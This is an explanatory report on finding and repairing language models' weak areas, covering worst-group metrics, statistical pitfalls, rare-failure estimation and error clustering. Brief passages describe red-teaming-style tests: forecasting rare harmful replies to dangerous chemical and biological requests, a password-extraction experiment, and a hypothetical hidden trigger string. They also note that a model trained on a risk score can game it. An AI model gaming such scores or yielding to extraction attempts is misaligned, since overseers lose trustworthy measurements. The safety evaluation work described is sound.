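# Repairing the weak areas of language models with targeted training data

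## How a model can be right on average and unreliable in one area

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on very large collections of text and then score it on tests. A test score is an average over many kinds of question, so a model with a high score may still fail often in one language, on one topic, with one grammatical construction or at one type of request. A *weak area*, or reliability hole, is a describable set of inputs on which a model fails much more often than elsewhere. Developers usually try to repair a weak area by changing the model's training data.

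Current models still have weak areas. TrainAI's *Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (2026), a press release from August, reports this result for some of the 30 languages in its new benchmark. TrainAI sells data services to AI developers, so the finding suits its business. But the finding is consistent with the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, from the same month, which says that the languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented online and that this limits how accurately AI systems serve their speakers.

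Models have less code and documentation to learn from in COBOL, Fortran and Visual Basic than in Python or JavaScript, according to OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, published in October 2026. Developers and business customers had told OpenAI that coding models often struggle with these languages, and the company now reports stronger results from its latest models. A language that is rare in training data can still be very important in practice. COBOL, for example, supports more than 40% of online banking systems and 95% of cash-machine transactions.

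### Training loss and the stages of training

Text reaches a model as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its *loss* on the token that actually follows is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The loss is zero if the model was certain of the token, about 0.69 if it gave a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. *Training loss* is the average loss over the training text. After each batch of text, an algorithm computes and makes a small change to the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to lower the loss. Each change is called an *update*, and a training run is a very long series of updates.

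Now split the text into domains, such as languages or subjects. If domain 1 supplies a share w₁ of the tokens and the model's average loss there is L₁, and so on for the others, then

total loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ

and each domain's pull on the updates carries the same weight w. Suppose one domain supplies one token in a thousand, and the model's loss there is 4, against 2 everywhere else. The total is 0.001 × 4 + 0.999 × 2, or 2.002. Halving the loss on the rare domain would be an enormous improvement for anyone who uses it, and it would lower the total only to 2.000. Lowering the loss on everything else by a tenth of one percent does the same.

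A model can learn a rare domain partly from related text, because some vocabulary, grammar or methods can carry over. For example, training on Portuguese helps a model somewhat with Galician. Researchers disagree about how much of this transfer occurs.

Training on general text in this way is called *pre-training*, and all later training is *post-training*. Andrej Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) lists the standard stages at the start of 2025 as pre-training, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards became another standard stage during that year.

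In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model trains on examples of good responses, with the loss calculated as before. *Preference training* uses pairs of responses to the same request, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict which response people will prefer, and use its scores as a reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is simpler. It skips the second model and widens the gap between the probabilities of the better and worse responses. Leandro von Werra's essay *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* explains that preference training is needed because a model that has seen only good answers learns to copy them but not to avoid bad ones.

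*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on scores instead of examples. The model attempts a task, an automatic check or a judge grades the result, and the algorithm makes the steps of well-graded attempts more likely. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads SSI, described the basic form in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). In that form, an attempt may run to thousands of steps, and the model learns nothing until a single grade at the end supplies the training signal for all of them.

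Developers pre-train on nearly all the text they can get, so the pre-training data has little on an area if few people wrote about it. In post-training, developers choose the examples and build the practice tasks, and an area can have little data because nobody decided to cover it.

### What the average rewards

Take a model that answers questions for the public. Common questions make up 99% of the traffic, and it answers 98% of them correctly. Rare questions make up the remaining 1%, and it answers 60% of those correctly. Its *average performance*, the score over all inputs, is 0.99 × 98 + 0.01 × 60, or 97.62%. Its *worst-group performance*, the score on whichever group does worst, is 60%. (A *group* is any part of the data that someone has marked off, in advance or by clustering: a language, a source, a topic, a type of error.)

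The developer has time for only one of two projects. One would raise accuracy on the rare group from 60% to 90%, and the other would raise accuracy on the common group by half a point.

| | Common group | Rare group | Average | Wrong answers per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 98% | 60% | 97.62% | 2,380 |
| Rare group repaired | 98% | 90% | 97.92% | 2,080 |
| Common group improved | 98.5% | 60% | 98.115% | 1,885 |

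The repair adds 0.30 points to the average, while the small improvement adds 0.495. Even answering every rare question correctly would add only 0.40. A developer who optimises the average will therefore neglect the rare group as long as half-point improvements are available elsewhere.

The second project does prevent more wrong answers, but the remaining ones are unevenly distributed. Rare questions make up 1% of the traffic but 17% of the original failures. Someone who asks only rare questions, because of the language they speak or the system they maintain, gets a wrong answer four times in ten. The developer may not notice, because a test of 1,000 questions drawn from this traffic would contain about ten rare ones, too few to measure accuracy on them reliably.

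The 97.62% figure at least weights each question by how often people ask it. A benchmark that gives every topic equal space can mislead in another way, which the economist Joshua Gans (2026) illustrates with a bridge in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. The pylons represent what the model knows, and the planks between them represent its guesses, which sag more over longer spans. If the bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

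In the full model, known points fall at random with density λ along a line of possible tasks, so the average gap between neighbours is 1/λ. The chance that a user's question lands in a particular gap is proportional to the gap's length, so the average gap around a question is 2/λ, twice as long. In a gap from a to b, the expected squared error at a point x is (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a), which is zero at either end and greatest in the middle.

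Gans concludes that scale improves the bridge but leaves it just as uneven. Doubling the number of pylons everywhere turns the spans into 1 and 4 metres, and 80% of the walker's distance is still on the longer ones. That would explain why headline scores can climb while surprising failures continue. Gans's model assumes that new knowledge arrives evenly, though, and a developer can choose where to add it. In the 10-metre stretch above, doubling takes two extra pylons and cuts the experienced span from 6.8 metres to 3.4. A developer who knows where the long span is can cut it to 3.6 with a single pylon in the middle of that span.

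Developers have four main ways to improve a model in a weak area. They can change the *data mixture*, the shares of training tokens or examples drawn from each domain, to give a rare domain a larger share and the others a smaller one. *Oversampling* means drawing from a domain more often than its size warrants, usually by repeating its data. *Reweighting* keeps the data the same but changes each group's weight in the loss, and so how much the group counts in the model's updates. *Targeted collection* means gathering or generating new training data for areas where people have seen the model fail.

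### Does uneven ability come from the data or from poor generalisation?

All four methods assume that a model's weakness in an area is related to that area's share of the training. Strong performance in some domains alongside surprising failures in others is usually called *jaggedness*. The two main accounts of its cause imply different things about what a repair will achieve.

On the first account, gaps in ability follow gaps in data. Von Werra argues this from the history of the field. Early models were good at things that are plentiful on the web, such as recipes and news summaries, and poor at code and mathematics, where good text was sparse. Code improved once developers used public software records, with 28 million repositories and more than a billion commits (recorded changes) a year. Mathematics improved as developers gathered text for it. For Qwen2.5-Math, a Chinese model, they accumulated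 up to a trillion tokens, some of them synthetic. Von Werra thinks science lags because published papers leave out most of the process, including failed experiments, design decisions and arguments with colleagues. Models still struggle where data is sparse, private or impossible to verify.

Karpathy (2026), another co-founder of OpenAI, makes a similar argument in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, an edited version of a talk he gave that April. He thinks GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5 because someone at OpenAI had added a large amount of chess data to pre-training, not because of a general gain in ability, as some people had thought. He says users are "slightly at the mercy" of what the labs include in the training data, and that outside the data distribution, "you struggle". He also thinks models improve faster at a task if a program can check the answers, and if a lab sees enough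 commercial value in it to build practice tasks.

Karpathy's example of a failure was a question about whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. The model advised walking, which leaves the car at home. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, which quotes the talk word for word, identifies the model as Opus 4.7, which was then state of the art and could rework a codebase of a hundred thousand lines. That was in April 2026, and the failure may not have lasted. An earlier popular example, miscounting the letters in "strawberry", had already disappeared by then, and Karpathy says that labs patched it.

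The chess story is suggestive but anecdotal. GPT-4 differed from its predecessor in much more than chess data, and nobody has published results for a version of GPT-4 trained without that data.

The second account attributes the same failures to how models learn. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," Sutskever told Patel. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every known problem and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, but to a greater extreme. Labs collect every competition problem there is and generate variations, but the resulting skill does not transfer to ordinary programming. Sutskever also suspects that researchers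 get ideas for reinforcement-learning tasks from the benchmarks they want to do well on, which would widen the gap between test scores and everyday performance.

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, gave a milder version of this argument in his December 2025 letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. To improve a model in one programming language or one area of finance, a lab may have to find or generate a lot of text for that domain, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, the lab may have to build many simulated environments for a narrow set of tasks. Ng writes that people generalise far more widely from far less data, though he allows that models do generalise to a limited degree. In the essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued from the labs' own behaviour that they would have little reason to build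 in skills such as making presentation slides if they expected models to learn them on the job. This inference is weak, because a company might build in a profitable skill just to avoid waiting.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Von Werra, the clearest advocate of the data account, also sees "no notable signs of generalization", and both camps agree that a model trained on enough good examples of a task gets better at it. They disagree about how far the improvement extends.

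If weak areas come mostly from gaps in the data, a lab can repair them by adding the missing data. Adding enough varied COBOL should produce a model that is good at COBOL, and a disappointing result means the lab added too little data or the wrong data. The hardest areas to repair will be those where nobody can obtain the data or check it. If weak areas come mostly from poor generalisation, the same repair will work for programs that resemble the new examples, but less well for programs that differ more from them. A lab that added banking programs will find that it also needs payroll programs, and then some other kind. Only a better way of learning would remove the need to keep adding new kinds.

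The repair itself may also make the model more uneven. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that more or different pre-training data may make a model's performance more even, while fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may make it less even by pushing towards specific goals. They offer this as a hypothesis to measure, and it matters when deciding at which stage of training to add the data.

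A higher score after a repair does not settle the dispute, because both accounts predict one. Nor does it show that missing data caused the failure, a question that an experiment on rare grammatical constructions addresses directly. To find out how far a repair reaches, the developer has to test on inputs from the weak area that look unlike the new training data, such as payroll programs if the training data came from banks. Von Werra gives a reason to do this even if the data account is right. Developers who find gaps through benchmarks and then generate data to fill them can fit the model to the type and format of the benchmark's questions, producing a model that scores well but disappoints its users.

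## Measuring worst-case performance

To judge a repair, a developer needs to know the model's worst-case performance before and after it. The term "worst-case performance" can refer to three different quantities, and a repair may improve one without changing the others.

Worst-case performance most often means performance on whichever group the model handles worst, among the groups a developer already knows. It is usually measured as *worst-group accuracy*. A developer may care instead about the *rare-failure rate*, the share of ordinary traffic on which the model fails, whether or not the failures belong to a named group. *Adversarial robustness* concerns whether someone trying to make the model fail can find an input that does.

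Suppose a model protects customers' records unless a request contains one unusual string of characters. Worst-group accuracy and the rare-failure rate will both miss this flaw if no group on the developer's list contains the string and no ordinary customer ever types it, but an attacker who finds the string will succeed every time. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) leaves adversarial inputs out of its tests because they generally don't resemble the unusual cases that real users bring. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a deliberate search for bad inputs can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

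### Accuracy on the worst known group

If L₁ is a model's average loss on group 1, and so on for m groups, then

worst-group loss = max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ)

and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the group accuracies. This is the definition in Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It also covers every possible mixture of the groups, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average and cannot exceed the largest loss in it. If worst-group accuracy is 70%, no change in how often people use each group can push overall accuracy below 70%.

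That guarantee holds only while the inputs inside each group stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of examples within the smallest group, and the worst-group accuracy of one existing method fell by about 34.7%. A model's average accuracy on Portuguese may also hide much lower accuracy on Portuguese legal letters.

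Sagawa and colleagues' best-known example uses photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image model, trained to minimise average loss, reached 97.3% accuracy on new images overall but only 60.0% on the worst group. It was at least 99.9% accurate on every group of training images, so checking the rare group in the training data would not have revealed the problem.

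### Why the lowest score misleads

Suppose a developer tests a model on 40 groups with 50 questions each, and the model's true accuracy is 80% in every group, so it has no weak area. The standard error of each score, which is roughly how far a score typically lands from the true accuracy, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 points. The lowest of the 40 scores will on average be a little over two standard errors below the true accuracy, near 68%.

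The developer sees a 12-point weakness, collects data for that group, retrains, and tests the group on 50 new questions. The expected score is 80% even if the training changed nothing, so the training can appear to have repaired a weakness that never existed.

Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Reusing the original 50 questions doesn't reliably prevent it. Retraining changes a model's answers to some borderline questions, and the developer picked this group because the model had gotten an unusually large number of those wrong.

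The same problem affects companies that run several experiments and report the winner. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), the bias is largest when samples are small, noise is high and the candidates are nearly tied. Comparisons of many small groups often meet all three conditions.

Real groups do differ, of course, so the practical problem is to work out how much of a low score is noise. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures of the gaps between groups ignore sampling noise and so exaggerate the gaps. A rough correction uses the fact that variances add:

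variance of the scores ≈ variance of the true accuracies + sampling variance

Suppose the 40 scores average 80% with a standard deviation of 8 points, which is a variance of 64. Sampling accounts for about 32 of that (5.7 squared), so only half of the variance reflects true differences between groups. If the true accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the true accuracy of a group that scored 60% is 70%, halfway back to the average. This group is probably weak, but its score will still rise by about 10 points on a retest without any repair.

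### Separating a repair from luck

The change that a developer observes after retraining has several parts:

observed change = effect of the targeted data + effect of any extra training + luck of the training run + (luck in the second test − luck in the first)

The developer wants only the effect of the targeted data, and can remove or measure each of the others.

A *confirmation set* consists of questions from the weak area that the developer used neither to find the area nor to train the repair. The developer scores both the old and the new model on it, so the bad luck that singled out the area in the first test affects neither score. *Valuing Winners* reports that separating selection from measurement in this way brings the bias close to zero for the option selected, but leaves a smaller sample for each step.

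The test set has to be large enough to detect the improvement. At 80% accuracy, the difference between two independent scores on 50 questions has a standard error of 8 points, so a true gain of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from noise. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.8 points. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their results question by question usually reduces the standard error further.

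A *random control* is a second model trained on the same amount of data, drawn at random from the same pool. It measures the effect of extra training. If the repaired model gains 9 points on the confirmation set and the control gains 7, most of the gain came from the extra training rather than the choice of data.

Training itself is partly random, because a *seed* (a number that starts the random-number generator) determines things like the order of the examples. The developer therefore has to train both models several times. If three targeted runs gain 2, 9 and 4 points and three control runs gain 1, 6 and 3, the averages are 5.0 and 3.3, but the runs vary too much for that gap to show that the targeted data helped. Reporting only the run that gained 9 points would be another case of selecting the best result.

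Finally, the developer has to check which group is worst after the repair. If one group rises from 60% to 80% while another falls from 70% to 62%, worst-group accuracy has risen by only 2 points. This check needs new questions for every group, with half used to pick the lowest group and the other half to measure it. Using the same questions for both would make the new minimum too low, for the same reason as the old one. Even with the split, another group may have lower true accuracy than the one picked.

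Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. If a developer tests 40 groups for a change and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, about two will appear to have changed even if none has. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, takes a table of per-question results and returns confidence intervals, paired comparisons and corrections for multiple tests. According to the paper that introduces it, a 2-point gap between models on a benchmark of a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

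### Wrong answers in the answer key

A group can also score badly because the test contains errors. A confirmation set can rule out bad luck, but it won't reveal these errors if its questions come from the same source, since they will have the same faults. If the answer key is wrong for 8 of a group's 50 questions, a perfect model scores 84%. A search for the lowest-scoring group will tend to find groups like this, which no training data will repair.

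Vendrow and colleagues checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks on which models had seemed to reach their limit. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one got wrong. They removed 26 of the 300 questions sampled from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and corrected the answer to one more. A question in another set, SVAMP, states that there are 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the official answer was 2.

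| Benchmark | Average errors per model, original | After cleaning | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

Some of the genuine failures that remained formed clear weak areas. When asked which of two events happened second, three models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, named the first over 85% of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to round up answers that were already whole numbers, and did so 20% of the time when the correct answer was prime. These models date from 2024, so the particular failures are probably out of date, but both patterns had been hidden among questions that people had dismissed as noise.

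The cleaning method finds only some of the bad questions, because it misses those on which every model agrees with the answer key. When comparing a repaired model with the old one, it is safer to inspect every question that either model got wrong, without knowing which model gave which answer. Correcting the key only where the repaired model failed would raise that model's score but leave uncorrected the key errors that lowered only the old model's score.

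### Running the same test more than once

So far each question has had one result, right or wrong. But many models give different results on different attempts. This matters especially for *agents*, models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as web browsers and databases.

Two agents can each succeed 60% of the time but fail in different ways. If an agent always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, it has a weak area that its users can learn to avoid and its developer can try to repair. If it instead completes every task on three out of five attempts, it has no such area, and collecting data for the tasks it failed in one run would only target random failures.

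*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference with a consistency score. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first agent above scores 1 and the second scores 0.04. The score is deliberately separate from accuracy.

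Researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA tests general assistance, such as web research, and τ-bench simulates customer service. Of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 contained errors, so the researchers used only the other 26.

Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Overall reliability is an average of consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence. Consistency stayed low even in the newest models. Most models handled technical faults such as a failed tool well, but many did worse when given reworded instructions. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably.

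Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a good average. The study is limited because it used only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and a language model to judge safety. The equal weights in the overall score are also a choice. Still, the study gives a good reason to run every confirmation question several times. A model that is right 90% of the time on each attempt gets all five attempts right only 59% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent.

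### Showing that failures are rare

Testing group by group works only for groups that somebody has thought of. To measure the rate of rare failures, the developer samples ordinary traffic and counts failures. If the sample contains none, the rate may still be above zero, and the *rule of three* gives an upper limit on it.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

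(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Medical researchers use this rule for side effects that a trial has not observed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for such researchers, says readers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The same question applies to an automatic grader, which may overlook failures.

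Fifty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 6%. Showing 99.9% reliability takes 3,000 failure-free trials, and showing 99.999% ("five nines") takes 300,000. Even these numbers understate the testing needed, because a model that only just meets the standard will nearly always fail the test. A model with a true failure rate of one in 100,000 has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure, while a model with a tenth of that failure rate has a 74% chance.

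The bound applies to the traffic as a whole. A group that makes up 1% of requests supplies about 3,000 of the 300,000 trials, so for that group the same failure-free run shows only 99.9% reliability. A model whose true overall reliability is 99.999% could still fail on every request from a group that makes up one request in 200,000.

### Sampling where failures are likely

Estimating a rare rate precisely takes far more trials than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about ten million trials. They reduce this number by testing mostly the inputs on which the model tends to fail, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling.

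They took nine word problems from GSM8K and replaced the names and numbers with variables, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. They tested three small models, taking the majority answer from several attempts at each version. The failures were highly concentrated. In a problem about juggling, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. In another problem, 81% of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved an area of 35, and the model kept getting 35 × 43 wrong.

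The method starts by sampling all values of each variable equally. It collects the failures, shifts the sampling towards the values that occur in them, and repeats this ten times. In the final estimate, each failure counts in proportion to how common its input is in the original problem set:

estimated failure rate = average of [failure (1 or 0) × P(input) / Q(input)]

Here P is the probability of drawing the input from the original set, and Q is the probability of drawing it under the new sampling. If an input makes up 1% of the original set and 50% of the sample, a failure on it counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The sampler also keeps drawing at least a tenth of its inputs from the original set, so that a failure on an input the new sampling rarely picks can't get an enormous weight.

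The headline result, a 156-fold reduction in the number of *inferences* (runs of the model) needed for the same precision, comes from a single combination of model and problem. The table shows the reductions for four of the nine problems, with 16 attempts per vote and a tenth of the sample drawn from the original set.

| Model | Problem 0 | Problem 2 | Problem 4 | Problem 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
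| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.4× | 1.9× | 1.2× | 17.1× |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.8× | 2.7× | 1.9× | too few failures |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 5.3× | 11.5× | 1.0× | 156.2× |

With four attempts per vote instead of 16, the 156-fold saving shrinks to 1.06-fold. Voting removes random errors and leaves the systematic failures, which are easier to target, but most users see a single answer and experience both. Kim and colleagues also count all the attempts behind one vote as one inference. They measured the savings by resampling stored answers, after running the models on the full set of inputs to find the true rates.

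The method works only if failures cluster, the inputs can be described as a list of variables, and every combination of values has a correct answer. Word problems with blanks meet all three conditions. Ordinary conversations have no such list, so a developer would have to build one, and the estimate would cover only the inputs that the list describes.

The final sampling distribution, a by-product of the estimate, may be more useful for a repair than the estimate itself because it shows which values cause the failures. Kim and colleagues suggest using these values as training data or test cases but have not tried it. A developer who trains on them will need a confirmation set that includes both new problems containing 2/7 and problems with other difficult fractions, to find out whether the model has learned to multiply fractions or only to handle 2/7.

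### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test with no failures can still show that the model came close to one. Jones and colleagues use this information from a small test to forecast the worst failure among a much larger number of requests. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p that the model produces the unwanted output, either from the model's own token probabilities or by sampling many responses. They then convert p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.

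They then take the ten highest scores. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and disasters, the highest scores often follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity:

log(share of prompts scoring above s) ≈ a × s + b

Extending the line predicts the score of the worst prompt in a larger set. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 scores above −2.0 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. The score rises by half a point for each tenfold increase in rarity, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should score about −0.5. Scores of −2.0, −1.5 and −0.5 correspond to failure probabilities of about 0.06%, 1.1% and 19%.

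Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong. The method fits a line to only ten scores, and the experiments assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts.

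Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out when the forecast goes wrong. (The machine-learning conference ICML lists the paper as *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*.) One source of error usually makes the forecast too high, which is safer than making it too low. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but on the logarithmic scale such a score is on average rarer than that, so the fitted line is too steep.

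The forecast can also be too low for two other reasons. The highest scores may curve upwards instead of following a line, or the test may lack a rare kind of prompt, so that the line describes only the other prompts. If a kind of prompt occurs once in 10,000 requests, a test of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while a test of 100,000 will contain about ten. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on real user prompts labelled toxic in a public dataset, scoring the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

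No forecaster can extract information that the test doesn't contain, so the method instead changes the model to make its worst scores easier to forecast. Fine-tuning repeatedly splits the training prompts into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment, forecasts the worst scores in the large set from the small one, and uses the squared error of the forecast as the loss. This can make the model more predictable by making it worse. In one run without safeguards, the forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks any part of an update that would reduce the forecast error by raising a prompt's risk.

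In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. The new training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model simply to leak the password less often reduced the error by a factor of less than 6, although both methods lowered the worst leak probability about equally. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the new method reduced the error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for ordinary training, and did better only after the researchers also calibrated both forecasts. On the toxic prompts, early attempts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

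Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the new test sets contained only kinds of input that the training had included. The forecast would still miss a kind of failure that nobody has sampled. Training a model to lower a risk score can also make that score unreliable. The password score measured only the first token of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them and the retrained model in none. By the rule of three, the retrained model's leak rate on those prompts is below about 0.04%, if the replies count as independent trials.

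## Finding weak areas and testing whether missing data is the cause

A developer can find weak areas that nobody has listed by looking for what the model's failures have in common. The usual procedure has six steps.

1. Collect the model's answers to a large set of test questions, with a grade for each.
2. Turn each question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
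3. Run a clustering algorithm on the embeddings. The best-known one, K-means, places k centres, assigns each question to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its questions, and repeats until the assignments settle.
4. Have a language model read examples from each cluster and describe what they share.
5. Compute the tested model's accuracy in each cluster.
6. Drop clusters with too few questions, whose scores are mostly noise.

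Identifying a model's weak areas requires looking at its correct answers as well as its failures. If algebra accounts for 30% of the failures and 30% of the questions, it is not a weak area, because the model fails algebra questions at the same rate as questions overall.

The clusters depend largely on the choice of embedding. In *Targeted Data Generation*, He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023) first used a general-purpose embedding, which groups sentences by meaning, and found errors scattered almost at random across the clusters. They then switched to the tested model's own internal representation of each sentence, which put many errors in a handful of clusters and few or none in the rest, so the meaning of a sentence may have little to do with why a model gets it wrong.

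### EvalTree's tree of skills

In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) embedded a description of the skill each question requires instead of the question. A language model reads the question and its solution and writes a phrase such as "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles". The algorithm splits the questions into between two and ten clusters, choosing the number that separates them best. It then splits each cluster in the same way until only single questions remain. Working upwards, a language model names each branch of the resulting tree based on the names of its sub-branches.

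The tree helps to describe a weakness at the right level of detail. EvalTree starts at the top and uses a statistical test to check whether accuracy in each branch is significantly below the developer's threshold. It lists a branch as weak only if accuracy is significantly below the threshold in the branch itself and in every direct sub-branch with at least 20 questions. Otherwise the search moves down. If a model does well at basic arithmetic but badly at abstract algebra, the search will pass over "algebra" and can stop at "abstract algebra".

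By default a branch needs at least five questions, but with a threshold of 40%, a branch of five can never count as weak at the usual 5% level, because a model with a true accuracy of 40% gets all five wrong 7.8% of the time. A branch of 20 counts as weak only if the model gets three or fewer right, and a branch of 100 only if it gets 31 or fewer right. The method doesn't correct for the number of branches it tests, so a large tree can still produce false alarms.

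On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% at counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% at the trigonometric skill above. To check that EvalTree finds real weaknesses, Zeng and colleagues also simulated a model with ten weaknesses they chose. In one simulation, EvalTree covered 81% of the true weak areas with a precision of about 71%, which is the share of questions under its reported weaknesses that belonged to those areas. A simpler method, in which a language model describes the differences between 50 failures and 50 successes, covered 95% of the true areas, but with a precision of only 48%. For example, it reported polynomials in general as a weakness when the weakness was in one set of formulas about their roots.

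Zeng and colleagues then used the weaknesses to choose training data. They had GPT-4o mini write 128 problems with solutions aimed at nine weak areas of Llama 3.1 8B, then trained Llama on them. Its accuracy on new MATH questions rose from 48.7% to 52.4%, about 2.5 times the gain from the same number of problems about mathematics in general. A similar experiment on data-science programming raised a DeepSeek model's score from 29.2% to 36.9%. Both results are averages over five training runs, with standard errors of about 0.3 points.

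This is good evidence that targeting improves average accuracy, but Zeng and colleagues report accuracy only on the whole test, so it is unclear whether the nine weak areas improved. The result can also depend on how the tree is built. With a different clustering algorithm, the programming model reached only 33.4%, losing nearly half of the gain.

### Grouping failures by the mistake

A model can fail two questions on the same skill for unrelated reasons. In trigonometry, it may use a false identity in one answer and make an arithmetic mistake in another, and different training data would help with each. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups failures by the mistake in the answer.

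The ErrorMap method gives a language model each failed answer, along with the question, correct answers from other models and any reference solution. The model identifies what a correct answer needs, checks the failed answer against each requirement, and writes a short label for the first major error, since later errors often follow from it. A model then sorts the labels into categories, revises the categories batch by batch, and assigns every failure to one of them.

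Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied this to 83 models and 35 datasets, sampling about a tenth of the failures, or roughly 7,000. The resulting catalogue, ErrorAtlas, has 17 categories. The most common is faulty logical reasoning, followed by leaving out something the question required, and then by computation errors. On three benchmarks known for demanding reasoning (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH), about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning, such as miscounting or omitting part of the answer. A developer who responded to a low score on these benchmarks by adding harder reasoning problems could leave many of the errors unaddressed.

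To check the categories, the researchers showed a second model each error with its assigned category and a random alternative. The second model chose the assigned category 92% of the time. This is an easy test because a random alternative usually fits poorly. The categories also describe what is wrong with an answer but don't explain why the model produced it. A "factual error" may involve a fact that was missing from the training data or one that appeared there often but that the model failed to recall.

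### Areas that the test leaves out

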